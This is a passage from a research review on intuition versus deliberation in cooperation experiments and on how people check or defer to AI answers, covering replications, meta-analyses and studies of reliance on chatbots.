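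Following the crowd and copying success can lead to opposite results. In Biswas's simulation, people accept answers unchecked because others do, whether or not it benefits them. If the regret scores are right, the population that always checked lost 0.15 less per task than the one that almost never checked. Yet checking nearly disappeared as unchecked use became visible. If people had copied whoever earned the most, checking should have spread instead.

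But the benefits of checking, like those of planning, may come too late for imitators to notice. People can see that a colleague who accepts every AI answer finishes early, while the errors may surface months later or in someone else's work. If people judge success by speed and volume, copying successful colleagues could spread unchecked use as effectively as copying the majority.

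## Experiments on quick and slow human decisions

The evolutionary models assume that people choose differently when they act on impulse than when they stop to think. Researchers have tested this assumption most often by studying cooperation, in experiments with tens of thousands of people in total. The first results, in 2012, suggested that people are more generous when they decide quickly. Larger studies have since found almost no difference, except when experimenters tell people to follow their emotions.

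### Ways to change how people decide

Experimenters cannot directly control whether people deliberate, so they try to make deliberation easier or harder, often with time limits. For example, one group has to answer within ten seconds, while another has to wait at least ten seconds. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, describes several weaknesses of this method. The limit usually applies only to the decision screen, so participants can think for as long as they like while reading the instructions. Ten seconds may also be too long to capture a first impulse. Finally, participants can miss the deadline, since a computer can enforce only the minimum wait.

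A second method is memory load. People keep a seven-digit number in mind while they decide, and a comparison group remembers three digits. The longer number takes up working memory that deliberation would need. Load can hinder deliberation but not encourage it, and it may affect the decision in other ways, for instance by making the payoffs harder to follow. Ego depletion is also meant to hinder deliberation. People first do a tiring task that requires self-control, which should leave them less able to override their impulses. Psychologists disagree about whether self-control runs out in this way.

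Some experimenters also tell people to trust their intuition or to reason carefully, and others have them write about a time when following their gut worked out well. These methods avoid deadlines and memory tasks, but people may guess what the experimenter expects and behave accordingly. For example, someone told to rely on emotion when dividing money with a stranger may well take this as a hint to be kind.

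These methods do not always produce similar results, as they should if they changed only the balance between intuition and deliberation. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* notes that cognitive load and time pressure have sometimes had different effects, so a result from one method needs checking with another.

### The social heuristics hypothesis

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people develop cooperative habits because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, where they meet the same people again and others can punish selfishness. On this account, people also apply these habits to strangers they will never meet again, unless they stop to think. The idea became known as the social heuristics hypothesis, and Bear and Rand later gave it an evolutionary basis with their model of dual-process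 cooperators.

Rand and his co-authors tested this with a public goods game. Four people each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each person gets back 50 cents for every dollar they put in. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $8. If one person keeps their $4 while the other three contribute everything, that person ends up with $10 and the others with $6. Contributing therefore helps the group but always costs the contributor money, as cooperation does in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

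In two experiments by Rand, Greene and Nowak, one online and one with students in a laboratory, some people had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least ten. The hurried group contributed more in both. But about half of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Critics led by Gustav Tinghög showed in 2013 that with everyone included, the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied that it was significant when they combined the two.

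Excluding participants who miss the deadline can make time pressure appear to change contributions when it doesn't. Suppose a third of people naturally decide quickly and contribute 70% of their money, while the rest are slower and contribute 55%, whatever the instructions. The average is then 60% both in the group told to hurry and in the group told to wait. If the experimenter drops everyone who misses the deadline, only the quick people remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to 70%. Quick people can easily wait, so the other group loses hardly anyone and stays at 60%. The analysis would then show a difference of ten percentage points.

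### The replication in 21 laboratories

A much larger experiment produced almost exactly this pattern. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories across 12 countries. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance. Rand supplied the original materials and suggested showing a countdown on the screen, which the original experiment lacked.

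Even with the countdown, only 34% of the hurried group answered in time. Among people who followed the instructions, the hurried group contributed 10.4 percentage points more than the group that waited, not far from the 15.3 points in the original data. When everyone was included, the hurried group contributed 0.4 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 1.9 points more. The results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance.

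Including everyone can also understate the effect of real time pressure if many people ignore the deadline. Here, though, the instructions did change how long people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group took between 11 and 16 seconds on average and the other group between 22 and 34. The exception was the University of Allahabad in India, where both groups took more than 40 seconds and only 8 of the 88 people under pressure met the deadline. If the deadline affected only the 34% who met it, the upper end of the confidence interval would correspond to an increase of about 5.5 points among them. The experiment is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

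Another possible explanation for the null result is that some participants misunderstood the game. More than a third failed questions about which contribution would earn the most for themselves or for the group, and someone who believes that contributing is profitable has no reason to contribute less after thinking about it. But when Bouwmeester and colleagues analyzed only the participants who understood the game, the difference was still close to zero, at −0.6 points.

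Other researchers have tried to get more people to meet the deadline. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani took away money for every second people spent deciding, and found no average effect of time pressure on cooperation. In another experiment, a redesigned deadline led to high compliance, and people cooperated more under time pressure. Because one positive result among many attempts is hard to interpret alone, the meta-analyses are important.

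### What the pooled experiments show

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. It covers 67 studies with 17,647 people that used all the methods described above, not just time pressure. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), intuition increased cooperation, but only in situations where selfishness always gave the individual the highest payoff. This fits the social heuristics hypothesis, because people who deliberate have no reason to cooperate less when cooperation benefits them.

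In 2020, another team pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 people, including those from the replication's 21 laboratories. They included participants who had not followed the instructions, and counted only games in which players decided once and simultaneously. Intuition raised contributions by 2.2 percentage points, about half the effect Rand had found when he included everyone.

Much of this increase came from six experiments in which experimenters told people to rely on emotion or on reason. The effect in these was about 15 points larger than in the time-pressure experiments. Without those six, the estimate fell to 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. Results also varied considerably less between studies, which suggests that earlier results had disagreed partly because researchers were pooling different kinds of experiment.

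Emotional instructions do seem to affect generosity. According to PsyPost's *asking people to use your heart rather than your brain increases prosocial behaviors*, researchers in a Swedish experiment told some people to decide by "relying on your heart, rather than your brain" and others to do the opposite, and those told to use their hearts were more generous. It is less clear what this shows about intuition, because the heart is a common symbol of kindness and the instruction may suggest an answer as well as a way of reaching it. An emotional decision can also be slow.

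Rand disputed the 2020 analysis when it first appeared as a preprint. In *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019), a working paper on 91 experiments, he used data from both earlier meta-analyses to argue that the effect had disappeared because the other team left out sequential games, in which players move in turn, and that badly designed experiments explained many of the null results. The other team then added the sequential games and still found no significant effect without the emotional instructions. They also found no clear sign that experiments with better compliance had larger effects. These checks seem to answer both objections, but they cannot fully settle the second, because experiments with better compliance may also differ in other ways.

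Experiments on simple giving have had similar results. One example is the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with someone who has no say. Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020), in *Altruism, fast and slow?*, combined 60 experiments on giving to charities or other participants, with 12,574 people in total. Intuition made people slightly less generous in 57% of the experiments and slightly more generous in the rest, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 47 of the 60. None of the four methods of prompting intuition they compared (cognitive load, depletion, time pressure and priming) had a significant average effect.

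| Evidence, with all available participants included | Effect of promoting intuition |
|---|---|
| Original laboratory experiment of 2012 | +8.6 points (95% interval −1.8 to 19.0) |
| Bouwmeester and colleagues, 21 laboratories | −0.4 points (−2.6 to 1.9) |
| Rand's 2016 meta-analysis | about +4.2 points |
| 82 cooperation experiments | +2.2 points |
| The same without six experiments on emotion | +1.0 point, not significant |
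| Only experiments registered in advance | +0.8 points, not significant |
| Fromell and colleagues, 60 experiments on giving | −0.015 standard deviations (−0.070 to 0.041) |

The best current estimate for cooperation, leaving out emotional instructions, is therefore an increase of about 1 percentage point, though zero is also plausible. In the $4 game, 1 point is 4 cents. An experiment would need about 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, so a typical experiment with a few hundred people provides very little evidence about it. A small experiment that finds a significant effect will almost certainly exaggerate its size.

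More recent work has moved away from asking whether intuition is generous. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), an updated review with a meta-analysis, covers cooperation, altruism, honesty, reciprocity and moral rules. Capraro concludes that intuition favours self-preservation: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they might suffer for it themselves), and dislike getting less than others. On this account, an intuitive response may be cooperative or selfish depending on what feels dangerous. That could explain why the average effect on cooperation is so small, but it also makes the theory harder to test unless researchers say beforehand which response feels safe.

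### Why a fast choice may not be an intuitive one

Some of the early evidence came from measuring how long people took to decide, without hurrying them. In the 2012 studies, people who decided faster contributed more. This may be because cooperation is intuitive, but people also decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, as the earlier evidence on patience showed.

Imagine someone who would give up $2 to provide a stranger with $6, but not to provide the stranger with $3. This person will quickly choose to give the stranger $20 rather than keep $1, and will just as quickly keep $10 rather than give the stranger $11. They will hesitate only when the two options are nearly equal in value to them. Even if they weigh the options in the same way every time, an experimenter who made generosity cheap would conclude that generosity was intuitive, and one who made it expensive would conclude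 that selfishness was.

Krajbich and colleagues found this problem in social decisions as well as in choices between sooner and later rewards. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) reached a similar conclusion about social dilemmas, attributing slow decisions to conflict between the options. Their finding weakens some of the evidence that Rand and other colleagues published in 2012.

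If conflict slows people down, people with a strong preference for cooperating or defecting should decide faster than people without one. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis covering 5,232 people, found that very prosocial people were quick to cooperate, very individualistic people were quick to defect, and people with weaker preferences took longer. Whether cooperation looks fast in an experiment therefore depends partly on who takes part.

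Chen and Krajbich (2018) modelled social decisions as a process in which people start with a bias towards one option and then accumulate evidence for each. With less time to gather evidence, the initial bias has more influence, so time pressure can make generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. If a deadline raised contributions by 5 points in half the population and lowered them by 5 in the other half, the average would not change, and an experiment that compared only averages would not detect either effect.

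Opposite effects in different people could cancel out and produce all the null results. Similar variation between studies would not rule this out, because the effects could cancel out within every laboratory. But this explanation needs independent evidence about who reacts in which direction, and such evidence has been hard to replicate. For example, a 2016 meta-analysis by Rand and others found that intuition made women, but not men, more generous. Fromell and colleagues later included many more experiments and found no reliable difference between the sexes.

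Fromell and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to work whether a person's first impulse is generous or selfish. In either case, choosing between the impulse and opposing second thoughts should require self-control, leaving less for another task soon afterwards. They found no sign of this reduction. However, the test assumes that using self-control depletes it, which is the disputed idea behind the depletion experiments. A null result could mean that there was no conflict between two processes, or that the conflict did not measurably reduce self-control.

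D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, suggest that the difference lies in how readily people imagine someone else's point of view. They asked 652 people, mostly students in northern Italy, to choose one of three ways to divide 96 points among four people. Choosers could keep 30, 27 or 24 points, and keeping fewer made the division more equal. The researchers scored these choices from 1 to 3 and had usable response times for 525 people.

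Among quick deciders, who took 10 seconds, people who scored high on perspective-taking were 0.19 points more generous on this scale than low scorers. The gap was 0.08 points among people who took 22 seconds. The researchers interpret this to mean that good perspective-takers think of the others straight away, and that more time draws their attention to what they would give up by being generous.

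This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. The statistical model explains only about 3% of the variation in choices. Concern for others, a different aspect of empathy, showed the opposite pattern, and neither effect was individually significant when the researchers analysed both together. They also measured response times without manipulating them, so a long response could reflect indecision rather than deliberation. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues acknowledge this and propose experiments that combine time limits with prompts to consider other people's views.

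### Memory load and immediate rewards

The experiments with time limits gave little support to the foraging models' assumption that automatic agents consume everything at once. Experiments with memory load fit it better. In two that Capraro cites, Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) found that people under load had less self-control when choosing between cake and fruit salad, and Hinson, Jameson and Whitney (2003) found that load made people value future rewards less.

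The cake experiment is closer to foraging than the experiments with money are, but choosing cake over fruit is different from eating all the food today and leaving none for tomorrow.

Load might also make people's choices more random, which can look like impatience. Suppose that people choose the later reward 70% of the time without load, and that load makes them pick at random in 30% of their choices. They would then choose the later reward in 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64% of cases, and would seem less patient although their preferences had not changed. If they chose the later reward only 30% of the time without load, the same randomness would raise the figure to 36%, and they would seem more patient. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by including offers for which most people prefer the immediate reward. Real impatience would lower the share of patient choices for these offers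 too, while randomness would raise it.

Cognitive load does not always favour the behaviour that is intuitive in the models. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, people played a repeated public goods game while remembering numbers, and cooperation broke down faster when the numbers were longer. Longer numbers also led to more punishment, because people more often punished players who had not been free-riding. This suggests that people need some working memory to sustain cooperation over time, for instance to keep track of what others have done, whereas Bear and Rand's agents play tit-for-tat in repeated games without any such effort. The result does not directly contradict the social heuristics hypothesis, which is mainly about one-shot games.

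### What experiments reveal about the models

These experiments can test whether people today resemble the agents in the models. For example, dual-process cooperators should contribute nothing to a one-shot game once they deliberate. If everyone were a dual-process cooperator and waiting made an extra 20% of people deliberate, average contributions would fall by 20 percentage points. But contributions hardly changed in the 21 laboratories. Either a ten-second delay has very little effect on whether people deliberate, or few people are dual-process cooperators.

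People who had to wait still contributed between 50% and 80% of their money on average, depending on the laboratory. Among those who understood the game, the range was 44% to 85%. Many people apparently had time to think, knew that contributing would lose them money, and contributed anyway. This supports Myrseth and Wollbrant's objection that the model leaves out real altruism. It is also hard to reconcile with the simple form of the social heuristics hypothesis, unless most of these people did not use the extra time to think about their own interests.

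*Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* compares decisions that children make under time pressure with ones they make after deliberating. Only the deliberate decisions became more prosocial with age, catching up with the intuitive ones by age 9 or 10. In these children, the ability to deliberate seems to develop along with an understanding of moral rules, so deliberation does not simply replace a generous impulse with a selfish calculation.

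The experiments cannot show which way of deciding natural selection favoured. If adults do cooperate by intuition, they might have inherited the tendency, learned it from their parents or picked it up through years of dealing with colleagues and neighbours. The social heuristics hypothesis emphasises this daily experience. A null result today also does not show that the models are wrong about the past, since selection may have favoured a trait under conditions that no longer exist.

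The experiments also do not measure fitness. In the experiment by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, the most generous choice lowered the chooser's own payment by €0.18. Researchers can measure how such a choice affects earnings in the game, but not how a general habit of deciding quickly affects someone's income, reputation or number of children. To apply the replicator equation, they would need to know that overall effect and how it changes as the habit becomes more common.

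None of these experiments lets people see how others decide, compare earnings and adopt the more successful approach. They therefore do not test the evolutionary models' central claim that the success of quick and careful strategies depends on how many people use each.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had two OpenAI language models play a public goods game in groups of four. GPT-4o answers directly, while o1, an early reasoning model, works through a problem first. In a one-shot game, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20. Li and Shirado then had groups with every possible mix of the two models play ten rounds.

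In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its cooperation. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 averaged 740. If players copied the highest earner in their own group, reasoning would tend to spread until everyone was worse off, but if they copied members of the most successful group, it would tend to disappear. Li and Shirado did not include either kind of copying, so this is only an inference from their payoffs.

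GPT-4o and o1 have long been out of date, and their behaviour is not evidence about human evolution. The experiment also did not reduce o1's score for the time it spent thinking, although it needed about 26 seconds per answer, compared with 2 for GPT-4o. Models that answer directly are not always cooperative. For example, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 23 of 100 trials of the same game. The experiment is useful for its design, because varying the mix of players shows how each type's payoff depends on the others.

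A similar experiment with people could add the missing step. Players would compete for goods in each round, using either a quick fixed response or a slower one that let them plan. They would then see everyone's method and earnings, and could switch methods. Some groups would start with 10% planners and others with 90%. If all the groups moved towards the same mix, that would be evidence of coexistence, while groups that stayed near their starting points would suggest bistability. To look for cycles, the experimenter could make the value of planning depend on how many people had planned several rounds earlier.

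Such an experiment would test whether real people copy successful ways of deciding, as agents in the models do, or copy only successful decisions. It would not show that quick or careful thinkers had an advantage in human history, because the experimenter would choose the payoffs.

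## Experiments and field studies of reliance on AI answers

Models of AI use assume reasons for accepting or checking an answer, so experiments and surveys are needed to show what people actually do. These studies show that people often accept wrong AI answers, and that they check more when checking is easy or accuracy is rewarded. It is less clear whether AI makes people think less overall, because some of the effort moves to writing prompts and reading replies. Almost all of these studies look at people individually, so they do not test whether unchecked use spreads through a population, as it does in Biswas's simulation.

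### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that usually takes some thought. People with AI access had a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People could ignore the chatbot, consult it or reject its answer.

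In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The figures for the AI group include the almost half of puzzles for which people never opened the chat. When people did consult the chatbot, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

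The table shows how accuracy and deference varied across the experiments. The average accuracy with AI in the first row assumes equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers.

| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, on average | Wrong AI answers followed, when consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
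| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% |

A chatbot that was wrong half the time still slightly raised average accuracy in four of the five conditions, because people got most of the puzzles wrong on their own. The advantage disappeared only when payment and feedback made people much more accurate on their own.

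In the second experiment, with 485 people, the time limit worsened people's judgement when they worked without AI. They did not consult the chatbot more often under the limit (49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without the limit). When the chatbot was right, it softened the effect of the limit: accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% among people who used it at least twice, and from 51.5% to 34.0% among people who used it once or never.

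Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong AI answer than to correct it, but most of this change came from failed corrections. In the pooled data, the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, while the share they replaced with another wrong answer rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The share they followed therefore rose by only about 4 points.

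The third experiment had 450 participants. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of it.

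Access to AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without, and it did not fall reliably as people received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

### Quick judgement or deference

The chatbot's wrong answer was always one that tempts people even without a chatbot. Someone who typed "10 cents" after reading it may have deferred to the chatbot, or may have had the same first thought and taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation. The rate at which people followed wrong answers therefore includes both deference and people's own quick judgements.

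A rough calculation can separate them. Suppose the people who consulted the chatbot in the first experiment would otherwise have solved 45.8% of the puzzles, the same share as people without AI. Wrong AI answers lowered overall accuracy by 14.3 points, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of those puzzles, so accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. People followed the wrong answer about 80% of the time, which means the chatbot changed the result from right to wrong in about a third of the cases where they followed it. In the rest, they would probably have been wrong without it. If people consulted the chatbot mainly on puzzles they found hard, its effect was even smaller.

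The chatbot's right answers are a better measure of its influence, because they usually conflicted with the tempting response. By the same calculation, they raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points on the puzzles where people consulted it. Some of this gain may have come from people who read the explanation and saw that it was correct, rather than from deference. An experimenter could isolate deference by having the chatbot give a wrong answer that hardly anyone would think of, such as 30 cents for the ball.

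### System 3 and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave use their results to extend dual-process theory, in which Kahneman called automatic thinking System 1 and controlled thinking System 2. They add System 3, reasoning that an AI system does outside the brain and that can supplement or replace the other two. Cognitive surrender means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate a task but still direct the reasoning themselves, as when they use a calculator. Nave adds in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that people surrender "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

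The experiments use a simpler measure. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, following its answer counted as surrender (73.2% of cases), and rejecting the answer and solving the puzzle counted as offloading (19.7%). The remaining 7.1% were failed corrections. But a person who works through the chatbot's explanation and misses the mistake also counts as having surrendered. The measure doesn't show whether people noticed that they had handed over the decision.

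AI also probably doesn't add a third way of thinking to the two in the evolutionary models. The chatbot supplies an answer, but the person still decides whether to accept it, either by habit or after some thought. A programmer who always pastes in the first reply may behave the same on a given day as one who trusts a tool after testing it for months. If the tool got worse, though, only the second would be likely to notice and stop relying on it.

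### Surrender or sensible trust

A simpler explanation for much of this behaviour is that accepting a source's answers unchecked can be the best policy when the source is usually right and checking takes effort. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be optimal where the AI is more accurate than the person.

In the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who delegates a task spends time using the AI and additional time checking its answer, and has to redo the task after finding an error. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds every error, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and redoing the task takes 10 minutes. Checking then takes 3 minutes on average, including the rework, and prevents a 10% chance of a wrong answer. It is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than 30 minutes of the worker's time. In an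 experiment that does not pay for accuracy, participants lose almost nothing by giving a wrong answer.

Trusting an AI too much is still usually a worse mistake than trusting it too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates the difference for a worker who chooses how long to check. In its main case, each extra minute catches the same fraction of the errors that remain. Let κ be the cost of the checking time that cuts the chance of missing an error to 37% of its previous level. Underestimating the AI's error rate by a factor of ten loses the worker 6.7κ compared with judging it correctly, while overestimating it by the same factor loses only 1.4κ.

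For example, suppose each minute of checking halves the chance of missing an error, and a missed error wastes 144 minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 1% of the time. If it is wrong 16% of the time, the best checking time is 4 minutes, which leaves a 1% chance of a missed error. A worker who thinks the error rate is 1.6% checks for only 41 seconds, which saves 3.3 minutes but leaves a 10% chance of a missed error. On average, this worker loses almost 10 minutes per task compared with checking for 4 minutes, but would look fastest to an employer who only timed the work.

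Some of the results above bear on whether people trust AI too much. With payment and feedback, people rejected twice as many wrong answers, as sensible users would when the benefits of checking rise. However, payment makes a correct answer more valuable, while feedback reveals that the chatbot is often wrong. Because the experiment introduced both together, it is unclear which of them mattered.

People in that group still followed most of the wrong answers they saw. Those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 40.6% of the puzzles on which it was wrong and 84.8% of those on which it was right. Their average was about 63%, nearly as high as the 64.6% for people who hardly used it. The chatbot users may well have saved some effort too.

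The rise in confidence looks more like a mistake. In the first experiment, AI access raised confidence by about 12 points but accuracy by only about 5. Participants who knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time would have had no reason to become that much more confident. But they weren't told this, and GPT-4o probably solves well-known puzzles of this kind when no hidden prompt makes it give wrong answers. Their expectations may have been reasonable for the normal product.

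People who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence followed fewer wrong answers. This fits both explanations, because checking is more useful to people who can correct the errors they find. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. That result is similarly ambiguous, because people who believe the advice is probably right have good reason to give an answer.

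A better test would tell people the error rate, or vary what they lose by being wrong, as *Counting the Bandages* suggests. Sensible trust could not explain why people still copied most of the chatbot's mistakes if they knew it was wrong half the time, could solve the puzzles themselves and would earn a substantial sum for each correct answer. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that people trust AI more than its accuracy in these experiments justified, but adjust when they can see its errors and lose something by them.

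### Making answers easier to check

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, easier checking should make them rely on AI less when it is wrong. The main experiments on this predate the current chatbots. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Earlier work had found that explaining an AI's predictions did not reduce overreliance, but in these studies it sometimes did. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn.

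*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises these effects as a tendency for people to rely less on a recommendation when checking it takes less mental effort than solving the task. A complete and accurate explanation can therefore fail to reduce reliance if following it is as hard as solving the maze, because people who turned to the AI to avoid that effort have little reason to read it.

This does not contradict the simulation by Biswas, in which easier checking helped only a little. People in the maze studies had no colleagues whose unchecked use of AI answers they might copy.

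Another approach is to show people where an answer is uncertain, so that they know when to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with help from a language model, and some saw signs of its uncertainty. When the display covered the output as a whole, people reported searching the internet on 51.2% of trials when the model was wrong and 39.7% when it was right. When the display marked uncertainty in the relations within an answer, people clicked links on 20.4% of trials when the model was wrong and 11.8% when it was right. With no display, or one that marked individual tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces), people did not check wrong answers reliably more than right ones.

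These results matter for the argument about surrender because they show that people can direct their checking towards likely errors if they have cues about where those errors are. The answers alone gave them few such cues. Even with the best displays, though, people left many wrong answers unchecked.

It may also help to hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing its top two answers made people much more accurate on the questions it got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the ones it got wrong, where human checking is most useful. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

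### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's could also reduce deference, since they would then notice when the AI disagreed with them. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested this in *Thinking Twice* with 130 people in the UK and two puzzles, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant must decide whether to switch. Each puzzle had five possible answers.

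One group had no AI and averaged 33%. Another could click on up to three ready-made ChatGPT prompts from the start and averaged 49%. A third could answer alone first, which almost everyone did, and then answer again with the same prompts available. This group averaged 67%, but its first answers averaged 38%, so most of its advantage appeared once people had access to AI.

ChatGPT's replies were scripted and always correct, so this experiment cannot show whether answering first protects people from wrong answers. Anything that made people consult the AI more would have raised their scores. The 41 people with immediate access clicked on 26 prompts in total for 82 puzzles, so they answered at least two-thirds of the puzzles without AI help. The group that answered first clicked on 52 prompts for 78 puzzles. The group with immediate access relied on AI too little, probably because a quick first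 answer made help seem unnecessary.

Most of the errors in this experiment therefore came from quick human judgement, whereas some of the errors in Shaw and Nave's experiments came from deference to the AI. Attempting the task first may reduce both kinds of error, but the evidence on deference comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. In that experiment, having to engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance but took more effort. Hussein Keke and colleagues could easily test for both kinds of error by repeating their experiment with replies that were sometimes wrong.

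### Less effort without less time

The evolutionary models represent the time and effort of careful thinking as a single quantity, but AI can reduce effort without saving time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,237 people using 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or finding spelling errors. One sample predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with GPT-4o.

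People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task on average, but completion times with and without AI did not differ overall. Predictions for working alone were accurate, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. Yu and colleagues call this the speedup illusion. People who disliked thinking hard were more prone to it, while experience with AI made no detectable difference.

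People spent the time writing prompts and reading answers rather than waiting for the model, which replied in about 3 seconds. In one logic exercise, people had to construct an argument with the same form as an example. They expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it made them almost two minutes slower, partly because GPT-4o gave long replies that were hard to follow. AI did save time on the harder tasks, by 26 seconds on average.

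It also lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a 7-point scale. This may explain the illusion, if people judge how long a task will take by how hard it feels. The result also partly answers the question of whether AI makes people think less, since on easy tasks people spent as long as before but found the work less demanding.

The analysis left out incorrect and careless answers, so it doesn't measure deference to wrong AI answers. It also doesn't cover long tasks, where AI can save far more time. But the illusion occurs in harder work too. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others (2025) in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%, although the programmers had expected to be faster. They were experienced open-source developers using tools from early 2025, and coding tools have improved a great deal since.

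Colleagues can see how long a task takes but not how hard it feels. This matters for models in which people copy success, because on easy tasks an AI user would look no more successful than someone working alone. Unchecked use could still spread if people tried it themselves and liked it.

### How people check AI answers at work

Most evidence from outside the laboratory is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about specific occasions when they had used AI. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary, workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical evaluation of its output, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more. The workers also said their effort had shifted from producing their own work to verifying and integrating the AI's.

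O'Brien and colleagues adapted these questions for researchers who write code. Each respondent described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. The team collected 527 accounts in July and August 2025, nearly all from people at US universities, and could classify 506 of them. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of respondents.

| Method of checking | Share of accounts |
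|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

Few people, then, described accepting code without any check. But running code mainly shows that it does not crash. A program that drops the wrong rows from a dataset may still run and produce a plausible average. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks like this from those that use independent evidence, such as a hand calculation or a colleague's opinion. They also point out that a light check may be enough. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a graph can see at once whether the lines are thicker.

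Experienced programmers reported the same kinds of checks as beginners, and no more of them. But people with less than about four years of experience tended to be more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience tended to be more confident in themselves. This could put beginners at particular risk, because they are less able to correct an error once they find it.

People's confidence in their evaluation of the tool's output had no detectable relationship to how they had checked it. It correlated more with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). People may be relying on trust instead of checking, but their written descriptions of how they checked were brief, which may have hidden a real relationship. For example, someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the results with what they expected.

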